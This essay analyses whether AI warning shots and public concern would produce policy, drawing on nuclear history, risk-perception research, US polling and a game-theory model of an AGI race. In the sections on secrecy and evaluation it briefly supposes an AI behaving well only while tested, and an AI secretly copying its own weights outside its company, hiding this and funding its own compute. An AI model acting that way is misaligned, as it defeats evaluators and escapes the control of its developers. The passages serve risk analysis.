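Politicians might act without any warning shot. The newsletter writer who argued that an AI catastrophe would threaten politicians' own lives thinks many people are inattentive rather than indifferent. If so, anything that gets their attention could help, including public statements by scientists and relatively harmless incidents such as the 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The writer reports that concern has been growing for more than 15 years and has grown very quickly since the start of 2026. The writer also thinks job losses could create the political will to stop AI even if no system escaped control.

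The writer's main example is nuclear weapons, whose destructive potential governments recognised before anyone had detonated one. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible. Nobody had yet achieved a chain reaction, but the American government began funding research within months.

That shows leaders can act on a scientific argument, but they acted by building the bomb, because they feared that Germany would get one first. After the war the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted nuclear disarmament, but they could not agree on how to carry it out, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The two countries did not agree to ban most kinds of nuclear test until 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. Leaders can therefore learn from a near miss, contrary to the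 bleakest reading of Branwen's argument, but in this case abstract knowledge of the danger had not been enough to make them show restraint.

The same could happen with AI. A president who became convinced that superhuman AI was possible might decide to build it before China did. Fear of death would restrain leaders only if they believed that AI could kill them even if their own side built it. That danger was much less obvious with the bomb, which stayed where its owners put it.

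One reader of the newsletter doubted that logic would convince people of the danger, because many beliefs depend on emotion. He suggested that a warning had to be visceral but did not have to be real, and recommended detailed fictional scenarios. There is some precedent for this. In 1983 Ronald Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it had left him greatly depressed. It is far less clear how much the film changed his policy.

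### What outsiders cannot see

By December 2026 the leading AI companies had stronger models than any they had released. Delaying release may be good for safety, since it gives a company time to test a model or let defenders use it first. But it also means that people outside the companies judge AI's abilities and dangers by weaker models.

The delay between a company's first internal use of a model and its public release matters more when AI improves faster. Suppose, hypothetically, that a measure of AI's abilities doubles every four months and the delay is eight months. The best public models would then score a quarter as high as the best internal ones. If the doubling time fell to two months and the delay stayed the same, they would score a sixteenth as high. If companies use their unreleased models to speed up research on the next ones, outsiders could miss the most important period.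 Such secrecy would bring back the part of the fire-alarm argument that public progress seemed to have answered.

Military secrecy hides other uses of AI from voters. Armed forces can show these uses to selected officials, who may see an advantage over rivals in what voters would consider a threat.

Evaluators can reveal some of what companies keep to themselves, but only if they get access to the most capable models and are free to publish what they find. They could still miss dangers, because a model that recognised a test might behave well until the test was over. A clean result could then falsely reassure people.

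The most convincing evidence of AI's dangers might come too late. Many people would probably be alarmed if engineers caught an AI system secretly copying its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to a computer outside the company. If the engineers stopped the copying, people would have a clear warning and time to act on it. But a system that could do this might also be able to hide it. If the first evidence came from a copy that was already running elsewhere and earning money to pay for more computers, everyone could see the danger, but they might no longer be able to remove the copy.

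## Whether familiarity dulls alarm

People may see a danger clearly and still stop worrying about it. According to the habituation claim, a danger of a given size worries people less the more often they encounter it, or the more gradually it arrives. The claim does not cover people who worry less because they have learned that the danger is smaller than they thought.

People can habituate to a growing danger and still become more worried about it. For example, if worry equals the size of the danger multiplied by people's sensitivity to it, worry rises by 40% when the danger doubles and sensitivity falls by 30%. Polls that show rising concern about AI are therefore consistent with habituation, and falling concern would not prove it.

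Three processes could dull people's alarm. Their idea of what is normal may shift, so that they no longer notice things that would once have startled them. This could happen to anyone who follows the news. Near misses that ended well may also reassure people, mostly those who run the system involved. Finally, the users of a technology may come to like it through use.

### How soon unusual weather becomes normal

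Weather is useful for studying shifting baselines because researchers can calculate how unusual each week was. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) analysed 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States, written between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, they counted the posts about weather and compared the temperature with the county's 1981–1990 average for that week. Some counties had recently warmed or cooled more than others, so the same departure from the old average was new in one place and routine in another.

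People wrote more about the weather when a cold week was colder than the old average, or a hot, humid week was hotter. But after a county had experienced similar cold for about five years in a row, people there no longer wrote more about it than usual. They seemed to judge the weather against what they had experienced two to eight years earlier, especially two to four. Reactions to heat faded even faster, though the estimates for heat are less precise.

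People found extreme weather just as unpleasant even after it became less surprising. Moore and colleagues also measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather, and these were still gloomier in extreme weeks after five to ten years of exposure.

A moving baseline can hide a very large change. Suppose a county warms by 0.05 °C a year, and people compare each year with the weather four years earlier. Every year will seem 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 °C warmer than usual, even the eightieth, when the county is 4 °C warmer than at the start. Moore and colleagues ran a more realistic version using high-emissions climate projections. The average anomaly, measured against people's moving baseline, stayed only slightly above zero for the whole century, and 26% of years felt cooler than expected.

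The number of posts measures what people find worth mentioning, not how much they worry about the climate. The researchers found some sign that recent local anomalies affect belief in climate change, but called this an initial result. They also thought people might not get used to storms, floods and wildfires so easily.

AI has changed much faster than the climate, so a baseline that lags by several years would hide less of its progress. Someone who compared the AI of December 2026 with that of four years earlier would be comparing it with ChatGPT in its first weeks, and the difference would astonish them. People may update their expectations of AI much faster than those of the weather, but as of early 2026 they had not fully caught up. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a slight majority of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected.

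### Gradual change and apparent jumps

Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, tested whether the same gradual change worries people more when it looks sudden. They told 799 people about an invented town where residents skated on the lake in winter. Half saw a graph of average winter temperatures from 1939 to 2019, and the other half saw a graph of whether the lake froze in each of those years. The researchers matched the strength of the trend in the two graphs.

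Participants then rated the effect of climate change on the town from 1 to 10. Those who saw the temperatures gave an average rating of 6.6, and those who saw the lake record gave 7.5. When the researchers repeated the experiment with data from five real lakes, the difference was slightly larger, at 6.7 against 7.8.

A follow-up experiment with 398 people suggested a reason. Of those who saw a lake record, 73% said the data contained a sudden shift, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures, although the underlying rate of change was constant. People who thought they saw a shift also rated the effect of climate change higher, whichever graph they had seen.

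These results suggest that people easily underrate gradual change even on a first look, and that a clear threshold makes this less likely. The difference was modest, though, and people who saw only the temperatures were far from indifferent. Each person looked at one graph once, so the results don't measure habituation directly.

For AI, a score that rises slightly each month resembles the temperature graph, while a yes-or-no question, such as whether a system can copy itself to another computer, resembles the lake. A change from no to yes might give people the "sudden" event that some writers want from a warning shot, even if the ability had grown slowly. But yes-or-no questions could also mislead people, who may relax while the answer is still no, even though the system is nearly there.

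### Near misses and the Challenger launches

*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, is the classic account of how near misses can reassure people. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets, and engineers had designed the joints on the assumption that hot gas would never damage the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found a damaged ring. They classed the damage as an acceptable risk because they calculated that the ring could lose even more material and still seal, and because each joint had a backup ring.

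Worse damage followed, and each time the engineers found reasons to accept a wider range of damage. On one flight in 1985, gas burned through a main ring and reached its backup, but the shuttle landed safely. In January 1986, the forecast for *Challenger*'s launch was far colder than for any earlier one. Engineers at the booster manufacturer advised against launching because cold stiffens rubber, but they had trouble proving their case, and their managers overruled them. A joint failed, and all seven people on board died.

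Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. She concluded that managers had mostly followed NASA's rules and sincerely believed the risk was acceptable, because they had accepted it in small steps. Many people had assumed that the managers knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule, but firing reckless managers would not have solved the problem Vaughan described.

It is reasonable to be somewhat reassured by a safe landing. Suppose engineers think it equally likely that a damaged ring destroys the shuttle on 1% of flights or on 20%, which gives an average estimate of 10.5%. After five flights with damaged rings and no disaster, the lower figure looks more plausible, and the average falls to about 6%. But 6% is still a terrible risk for a crewed flight, and the calculation assumes that the damage is not getting worse. The engineers mistakenly treated survival as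 evidence that they understood the rings, even though the damage showed they didn't.

*Challenger* is a single case, and Vaughan studied it because it ended in disaster. Engineers accept many anomalies that never hurt anybody. But experiments give her argument some support. In 2008 the decision researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley published experiments in which people judged the manager of an unmanned spacecraft mission. When the mission escaped failure only by luck, people rated the manager's decisions nearly as highly as after an ordinary success. In later work with Matthew Cronin, Dillon and Tinsley found that people took more precautions when they heard how nearly a hurricane had caused damage than when they heard only that it had caused none.

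The staff of AI companies may be most exposed to this kind of reassurance, because they see models misbehave in tests far more often than the public does, and nearly every episode ends harmlessly. The break-ins of 2026 also ended harmlessly, in the sense that nobody died. A company that decides case by case whether such behaviour is acceptable could repeat the steps Vaughan described. Setting a limit in advance would at least force the company to notice when it changes that limit.

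### Dread, unfamiliarity and liking

*Perception of Risk* (1987), by the psychologist Paul Slovic, summarised a decade of research on why some dangers frighten people more than others. He and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear reactors, on qualities such as how new, voluntary or controllable they were. Two dimensions explained most of the differences in the ratings. Hazards scored high on "dread" if people saw them as uncontrollable, deadly, potentially catastrophic and unfair to those who bore the risk. They scored high on "unknown" if they were new, hard to observe, poorly understood by science or slow to show their effects.

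Dread mattered much more than unfamiliarity in how laypeople judged hazards. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier they thought it was and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. Nuclear power had supplied American homes for two decades when members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, ranked it the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. Two decades of use had evidently not removed the dread, though few people had any personal experience of reactors.

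AI scores high on both dimensions for anyone who fears losing control of it. People who use a chatbot to write letters become more familiar with AI, but they learn little about whether a much more capable system could escape its developers. Familiarity might therefore reduce everyday unease without reducing the fear of losing control.

Slovic also pointed out that people read some accidents as signals. A train crash that kills many passengers may cause little alarm beyond the families affected, because people think they understand trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor can alarm a whole country, as the one at Three Mile Island did in 1979 even though it caused no immediate deaths. If people come to see AI as they see trains, an incident that would have been a warning shot in 2026 might seem like an ordinary accident in 2030.

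Experimental evidence also suggests that people see less risk in a technology they like. In a study published in 2000, Melissa Finucane, Slovic and colleagues told people that a technology such as nuclear power was very beneficial, but gave them no new information about its dangers. People tended to judge it less risky afterwards. They could likewise come to see a useful chatbot as less risky, even if its maker offered no argument about safety.

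### Concern about AI since 2021

Concern about AI has not fallen as people started using it, though it should have if familiarity were the main influence on public opinion. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives six years of answers to the same question. Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI are rare. The table shows the percentage of American adults who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The last column, from Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), shows how many had used ChatGPT.

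| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over | Used ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% | – |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% | – |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% | 18% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% | 23% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% | 34% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% | 44% |

The share of people more concerned than excited about AI rose by 14 points between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT made AI widely visible, and then barely moved for three years while AI systems improved greatly. A shifting baseline would produce this pattern, because people would react to the arrival of AI and then get used to each improvement. But the question doesn't measure how strong people's concern is, so someone who was mildly worried in 2023 and terrified in 2026 would have given the same answer both times.

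The steady total also combines opposite trends. Among people aged 50 to 64, concern fell from 59% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. This is the best sign of habituation in the data, and the fall is probably too large to be chance. People entering or leaving the age group in those three years could explain only two or three points of it. Most of the change was towards mixed feelings, as the share who were more excited than concerned rose only from 7% to 8%.

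Adults under 30 moved the other way, from 42% to 55%, and they are among the heaviest users. Many of them seem worried about work. The share of them expecting AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Among all adults, it rose from 64% to 71%. Gallup, which asks about the next ten years, found a similar rise, from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026.

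Familiarity has not made Britons fonder of AI either. According to Ipsos' *The British reserve*, the share who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks fell from 46% in 2023 to 38% in 2026. The share who were excited about such products fell by eight points in the last year, to 29%. The average share excited across the 32 countries surveyed was 51%, so British and American polls are a poor guide to the rest of the world. In a YouGov poll from December 2025, 75% of Britons were also at least somewhat concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity.

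Pew ran its 2026 survey in June, before companies disclosed that summer's break-ins, so the table cannot show how people reacted to them. Polls from the autumn are mixed. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a rapid rise in concern by September. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an Associated Press-NORC poll in which 64% of Americans said that AI was developing too fast. On this question there is no sign of a jump. In February, almost the same share, 63%, told Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly, even though Pew also let people say they were unsure, which 16% did.

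### Whether users worry less

Regular users of AI are less anxious about it than other people. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the progressive polling project Navigator Research, reports that 26% of frequent users felt more anxious than hopeful about AI, compared with 58% of people who used it rarely or never. The technology news site DIGIT describes a similar gap in a Tony Blair Institute survey of more than 3,700 British adults, in which 26% of regular users saw AI as a risk to society, compared with 56% of people who had not used generative AI in the past year.

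Using AI may have calmed these people, or they may have been more willing to use it because they were already calm. There is good evidence that worry leads some people to use AI less. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that 42% of people in a British study deliberately limited their use of AI, largely because of fears about privacy and security.

A rough calculation also counts against a strong calming effect. Between 2024 and early 2026, the share of Americans who used chatbots rose from 33% to 49%, though Pew changed the wording of its question. If using AI caused the whole 32-point gap that Navigator found, this 16-point rise should have cut anxiety by about 0.16 × 32 = 5 points. Instead, concern in Pew's surveys rose from 51% to 52%. Trends by age also count against a strong effect. Americans under 50 are twice as likely as older people to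 use ChatGPT, yet the youngest adults have become much more worried.

Using AI could still calm people. For example, bad news could have raised concern by five points while use lowered it by five. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and check whether those who took up AI then became calmer than similar people who did not. On present evidence, selection probably explains a good part of the gap, and use may explain some of the rest.

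Most people who use AI often or love it still want more regulation of it. In Navigator Research's October poll, 62% of frequent users wanted more regulation, compared with 66% of all adults. Among people who said they loved AI, 57% wanted more.

### What reading about AI's dangers does

Experiments can test how a single piece of news changes people's views, which polls cannot do. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They showed some people headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, and others headlines about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Whichever headlines they read, people worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

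So the public can respond to warnings about AI, and worrying about one danger does not crowd out the others. But Hoes and Gilardi measured reactions soon after a single reading, and their headlines were general warnings rather than reports of particular incidents. An experiment on habituation would have to show the same people reports of ten incidents, say, over several months. If they reacted less to the tenth than people who saw only that one, the earlier nine would have dulled their reaction.

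### Concern and political priority

Many people are concerned about AI, but until recently few named it as a top problem. Gallup (2026) asks Americans every month to say, in their own words, what the country's most important problem is. From January to July 2026, answers about the advance of computers and technology never exceeded 1%. Gallup had no separate category for AI. It may have counted people who feared losing a job to AI under unemployment, but that category never exceeded 3%.

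AI then rose quickly among the public's priorities. Navigator Research asked people to choose, from a list, the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share who chose AI went from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in early October. No other issue on the list grew as much that year. Over the same ten months, support for more regulation rose only from 60% to 66%. Most of the people who added AI to their five issues had probably already favoured regulating it.

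Naming AI among one's top five issues is still a weak commitment. In October, 61% chose inflation and the cost of living, 44% jobs and the economy, and 41% healthcare, while AI was level with crime and taxes. Saad (2026) reports in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led voters' priorities shortly before the November elections. AI's rise in the ranking is also too recent to tell whether it will last. If people get used to AI incidents as they did to unusual weather, the rise should fade even if the incidents continue.

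One reason for the low ranking may be that people expect AI to hurt others more than themselves. While 79% of Americans think AI will reduce the number of jobs in the country, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found that 27% of workers fear technology will make their own job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. Local effects produce stronger feelings. In *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026), seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre near their home, and 48% opposed it strongly.

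In the Associated Press-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China. But in February, 67% told Pew Research Center that they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024.

Congress had little reason to think voters would punish it for doing nothing. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) found in April that only 6% of senior congressional staff expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues in the midterm elections. Voters who did care had no obvious party to choose. In a July Pew Research Center survey, 51% of Americans said they agreed with neither party on AI policy.

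## How public alarm does or does not become policy

A law on AI could pass with little electoral pressure, or fail despite strong public feeling. In 1978 Congress deregulated the airlines, though few voters had asked for it. In 2013, four months after a gunman killed 20 children at a Connecticut school, a bill to extend background checks on gun buyers failed in the Senate, even though about nine in ten Americans supported checks for all buyers.

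Political scientists have several accounts of what must happen for public alarm to become law. Most rest on American cases whose outcomes were already known, so they explain past laws better than they predict new ones.

### Why attention fades and what it leaves behind

In *Up and Down with Ecology*, Anthony Downs (1972) described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. With smog, for example, only some doctors and campaigners worry at first. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and politicians promise to solve the problem quickly. Next, people learn that cleaner air would be expensive and that much of the smog comes from driving, which they enjoy. Some then lose heart, some avoid the subject, and others get bored, while a newer problem takes over the news. In the last stage, smog gets little attention apart from occasional revivals of interest.

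This differs from habituation. People in Downs's cycle lose interest because they have learned what they would have to give up to solve the problem, even if the danger still seems as bad as before.

Downs thought an issue was likely to go through the cycle if it had three traits: most people do not suffer from it directly, it results from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and it is not exciting enough to hold attention. AI has the first two so far. Few people have suffered serious harm from it, while its users and developers gain a great deal. It may not have the third, since journalists keep having new models and incidents to report.

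Public attention can leave institutions behind even when it fades. Downs's example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the American government set up to fight poverty and which kept running programmes after the public lost interest. Congress replaced the office with a smaller agency in 1975 and abolished that agency in 1981, but Head Start, the preschool programme the office launched, still exists.

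*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested the idea by counting 2,071 occasions between March 1933 and July 1982 on which the federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Nearly every policy area had a clear peak decade for these changes, which came during or just after the peak of public concern. In areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s, activity averaged 66% higher after the peak decade than before it.

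That average probably overstates the support for Downs, because the first "decade" in the data lasted less than seven years and the last one more than twelve. Activity on welfare roughly doubled after its peak in the 1960s, from 1.0 event per year to 2.0, but activity on transport fell from 2.2 to 1.8.

Public support can also outlast attention. Resources for the Future's *Environment an Enduring Concern* reviewed a decade of polls and found that Americans had largely stopped naming pollution as one of the country's biggest problems but still supported protecting the environment. If AI drops down the list of public priorities after its rise in late 2026, people may still want it regulated, but politicians will have less reason to hurry. Much therefore depends on what they pass before attention fades.

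### Policy windows and the groups that use them

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why a government acts in one year and not another. Kingdon argued that three things usually develop separately: officials come to see a condition as a problem, specialists work out solutions, and the political mood changes. A major reform becomes possible when all three coincide, a moment he called a policy window. Windows close quickly, so a reform also needs people who already have a proposal and can attach it to the problem that has officials' attention.

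Nearly 50,000 people died on American roads in 1965, but the toll had been high for decades. Engineers already knew how to make cars safer, and Congress had recently required safety features in cars the government bought. In March 1966, General Motors admitted that it had hired detectives to investigate Ralph Nader, a lawyer who had written a book attacking the industry. The scandal turned political opinion against the carmakers, and within six months Congress passed a law setting safety standards for all new cars.

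A rough calculation shows why a ready solution matters. Suppose each of the three elements is in place one month in five, independently of the others. All three then coincide in 0.8% of months, or about once in ten years. If the solution is always ready, the other two coincide in 4% of months, or about once in two years.

This is the reasoning behind the "policy ready" criterion for warning shots. It also supports a proposal by MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher (2025) in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor AI development and stop it on demand. They expect the world will need to stop, but argue that even people who disagree should want the ability to do so. But rival governments would have to let others monitor their computing facilities, so building the switch would itself take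 much of the political will that is now missing.

*Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Thomas Birkland, 1998) compares natural disasters with industrial accidents. Birkland found that most focusing events changed which issues dominated debate in their field, and that they could lead interest groups to mobilise. Groups that wanted change often tried to widen the issue, while others tried to contain it. The outcome depended on both the event and which groups were already active in the field.

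The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 is an example. Congress had argued about oil spill laws for more than a decade without agreeing on one. When the tanker hit a reef in Alaska and spilled about ten million gallons of crude oil, environmental groups and fishermen could use the disaster to press for rules that already existed in draft. The oil companies could not contain the issue because viewers saw pictures of dying seabirds every night. According to AI Impacts, the main results came from the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which phased in double hulls for tankers and banned some tankers from the waters where the spill had happened.

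### Long calm, sudden change and overshoot

In *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, Baumgartner and Jones (1991) asked why policies that had barely changed for decades could collapse within a few years. They studied eight American issues over the twentieth century, using news coverage, congressional records and other data. In quiet periods, a small circle of officials, companies and legislators controls an issue, helped by its favourable public image. When that image turns bad, outsiders such as courts, state governments and other congressional committees get involved. The change reinforces itself because each newcomer brings more attention, which attracts others.

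In 1957 officials at the US Department of Agriculture believed they could eradicate the fire ant, and the government sprayed nearly all of the American South with pesticides. Two decades later the public associated pesticides with cancer and toxic waste, and the government had banned most uses of DDT, the best-known pesticide.

*Essays on Policy Dynamics* attributes this pattern to political institutions and decision-makers' limited attention. If that is right, several years without a major AI law are weak evidence that none is coming. A forecaster who assumes the quiet period will continue will miss a sudden change, which is one form of sleepwalk bias. But the theory doesn't predict when such a change would happen. It also allows for bursts of enthusiasm, in which governments build institutions that protect a new industry for decades, as they did with nuclear power in the 1950s. A government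 excited about AI now could create agencies that make later restrictions harder.

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how alarm can grow without new evidence of danger. People judge a risk partly by how easily they can think of examples, and they take other people's worry as a sign that something is wrong. As more people speak up, examples become easier to recall, and more people worry. Some people who doubt the danger keep quiet or join in because they fear disapproval. Campaigners can start this process deliberately, with good or bad results.

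The standard example of public alarm becoming policy is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls built beside an old chemical dump that began to leak in the 1970s. According to Quillette's *How Availability Cascades Are Shaping Our Politics* (2020), officials found the leaks too small to harm anyone's health, but local campaigning and news coverage spread the alarm anyway. The government eventually moved hundreds of families away, and in 1980 Congress passed a law to clean up toxic sites nationwide. This account omits that New York's health commissioner declared an emergency in 1978, and experts still dispute how much harm the chemicals did. Love Canal shows that alarm can spread quickly and change the law, but it is a doubtful example of overreaction.

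Experiments give better evidence that fear can be out of proportion to risk. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, asked people what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When the description was vivid, people offered about the same amount to remove a large risk as to remove one ten times smaller. In another experiment, people demanded the same payment to accept a 1% chance of a painful but harmless electric shock as to accept a certain one.

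A vivid description of an AI catastrophe might frighten even people who think one very unlikely. Advocates of AI safety could benefit from that fear, but their opponents could reasonably call it a panic. To guard against such panics, Kuran and Sunstein proposed giving civil servants more protection from mass demands for new rules, but this would also protect officials who were ignoring a real danger.

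### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

On 28 March 1979 a cooling failure and operator mistakes caused a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped, and the harm to health was too small to measure, but about 140,000 people left their homes. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a similar accident and a cover-up, had opened twelve days earlier.

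A comparable accident in 1966 had caused no such alarm. Part of the fuel melted in a reactor near Detroit, also without measurable harm, and few Americans heard about it. By 1979 a national movement against nuclear power had formed, with lawyers and scientists who could explain that year's accident to reporters. This fits Birkland's emphasis on organised groups and the observation in *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an overview of research on focusing events, that such events work differently at different times.

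The legal response in the United States was substantial but not hostile to the industry. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety regulator, tightened its rules on operator training, control room design and emergency planning. The industry set up its own institute to inspect plants and compare their performance, because companies now knew that an accident at one badly run plant could ruin them all.

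The Three Mile Island accident probably deepened and prolonged a slump in reactor construction that would have happened anyway. Cohen and Lichter noted in *Nuclear Power* that utilities had ordered no new plants since the accident and had cancelled many. They mostly blamed activists, anxious citizens and the media for taking over decisions that experts used to make. But the decline had begun before the accident. AI Impacts points out that safety regulation was already getting stricter and that utilities had already cancelled many planned plants. Demand for electricity was also growing more slowly than expected, and building costs were soaring. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, including those ordered years before the accident. They finished many of the older projects, and the number of working American reactors rose from about 70 in 1979 to about 110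 in 1990.

Chernobyl was far worse. On 26 April 1986 a reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded and spread radioactive material across Europe. About 30 people died within three months, and the World Health Organization estimates that radiation will have caused about 9,000 cancer deaths, though other researchers dispute the figure. The third major accident was at Fukushima in Japan in 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami cut off cooling to several reactors. One estimate puts the eventual cancer deaths at about 130.

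| Country | Accident | Change in law or policy | Change in reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Three Mile Island | Stricter safety rules | No new construction for decades, but many unfinished plants completed |
| Sweden | Three Mile Island | Referendum in 1980, then a decision to close all reactors by 2010 | Six still running |
| Soviet Union | Chernobyl | Promise of more openness | Slower construction, but Chernobyl's last reactor ran until 2000 |
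| Italy | Chernobyl | Referendum in 1987 against nuclear power | All closed by 1990 |
| France | Chernobyl | No change of course | Construction continued into the 1990s |
| Germany | Chernobyl | New environment ministry within six weeks | Existing reactors kept running |
| Germany | Fukushima | Decision in 2011 to close all reactors by 2022 | Last ones closed in 2023 |
| Japan | Fukushima | New regulator | All shut down, some later restarted |

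The size of the accident explains little of this variation. France and Italy reacted in opposite ways to Chernobyl. Germany kept its reactors after fallout from Chernobyl reached its farmland, but decided to close them all after the much less deadly accident at Fukushima, in Japan.

Dependence on nuclear power explains more. In 1986 it supplied about 70% of France's electricity and less than 5% of Italy's, so Italy could give it up more easily. Ukraine could not spare even the remaining reactors at Chernobyl. In Germany, a strong anti-nuclear movement had spent decades building support, and an earlier government had passed a law to phase out nuclear power. The government of 2011 had only recently weakened that law. If AI follows the same pattern, countries will find it harder to react to an accident once their hospitals, banks and armies depend on the systems involved.

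### When disasters lead to international agreements

The Soviet government said nothing publicly about Chernobyl until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. Within five months, governments had adopted two treaties, one requiring countries to notify others of a nuclear accident and the other arranging mutual help. They could act that quickly because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already existed, had both Cold War blocs as members, and had drafted guidelines on both subjects after the Three Mile Island accident. That accident had led to no treaty because its effects stayed inside the United States, but the guidelines drafted after it provided most of the text for the later two.

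A comparison of Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, the ozone treaty and COVID-19 suggests five conditions that make an international agreement more likely: an institution that can bring governments together and draft a treaty, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, aligned political interests, and a ready solution. Because the conditions came from these cases, the same cases cannot test them. The sinking of the *Titanic* and the Fukushima accident provide a rough check.

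| Condition | *Titanic*, 1912 | Fukushima, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing institution | No | Yes |
| Clear cause | Yes | Yes |
| Harm across borders | Yes | Slight |
| Aligned interests | Mostly | No |
| Ready solution | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Treaty within 21 months | Non-binding action plan and declaration |

The *Titanic* carried passengers from many countries, and no international body for shipping existed when it sank. Britain invited other governments to London, and in January 1914 they signed a convention that required enough lifeboats for everyone on board, a constant radio watch and an ice patrol in the North Atlantic. These measures were fairly cheap, and a shared rule meant no country's shipping lines would lose business by adopting them. The First World War stopped the convention from taking effect on schedule.

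After Fukushima, the IAEA had the staff and experience to draft a treaty. Switzerland proposed a binding rule that would have pushed countries to upgrade old reactors towards the safety standards for new ones. The United States and Russia, which had many old reactors, opposed it, and in 2015 governments adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

So an institution can speed up a treaty, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. Aligned interests and harm across borders distinguish the two cases better. But "aligned interests" comes close to restating the result, since governments that sign a treaty evidently thought it suited them. Using aligned interests to predict a treaty requires estimating beforehand what each government would lose under the proposed rule and whether rivals could gain by refusing it.

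### A race that a disaster might not slow

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* offers a mathematical reason to expect badly misaligned interests over AI. Its author, the economist David Tan, models two countries racing to deploy AGI. The first to deploy becomes the leader and the other the follower. Let

- *V* be the value of AGI if it is safe,
- *S* the share of that value that goes to the follower,
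- *p* the chance that AGI is safe when the leader deploys it,
- *D* the loss that each country suffers if it is not,
- *I* the cost of deploying it.

The two countries can then expect

Leader: (1 − *S*)*pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*

Follower: *SpV* − (1 − *p*)*D*

A country prefers to lead when the leader's payoff is higher. The term (1 − *p*)*D*, the expected cost of disaster, appears in both lines, because an unsafe AGI harms both countries whoever deployed it. It therefore cancels, and a country prefers to lead whenever

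*V* > *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*p*)

The condition no longer includes *D*. Suppose, using invented figures, that *V* is $6 trillion, *I* is $1 trillion, *S* is 0 and *p* is 50%. The table shows what happens when *D* rises, and then when *p* falls instead.

| Case | Leader | Follower | Advantage of leading |
|---|---|---|---|
| *D* = 10, *p* = 50% | −3 | −5 | 2 |
| *D* = 100, *p* = 50% | −48 | −50 | 2 |
| *D* = 10, *p* = 10% | −9.4 | −9 | −0.4 |

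In the first two rows, deploying AGI makes both countries worse off than if neither had deployed it, yet each would rather lead than follow, even when the disaster is ten times worse. Tan calls the range of values where this happens the "suicide region". He contrasts it with a nuclear standoff, where a country that does not attack can expect to survive. The damage from war then counts only against attacking, so the more damage a war would do, the less attractive an attack becomes.

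On this account, a warning shot persuades both countries that *D* is larger than they thought, but they keep racing and might even speed up. If each country thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's, the advantage of leading grows by *D* multiplied by the difference in safety. If *D* is 100 and the difference is ten percentage points, that adds 10 to the advantage, and a country would want to lead even if AGI had no economic value.

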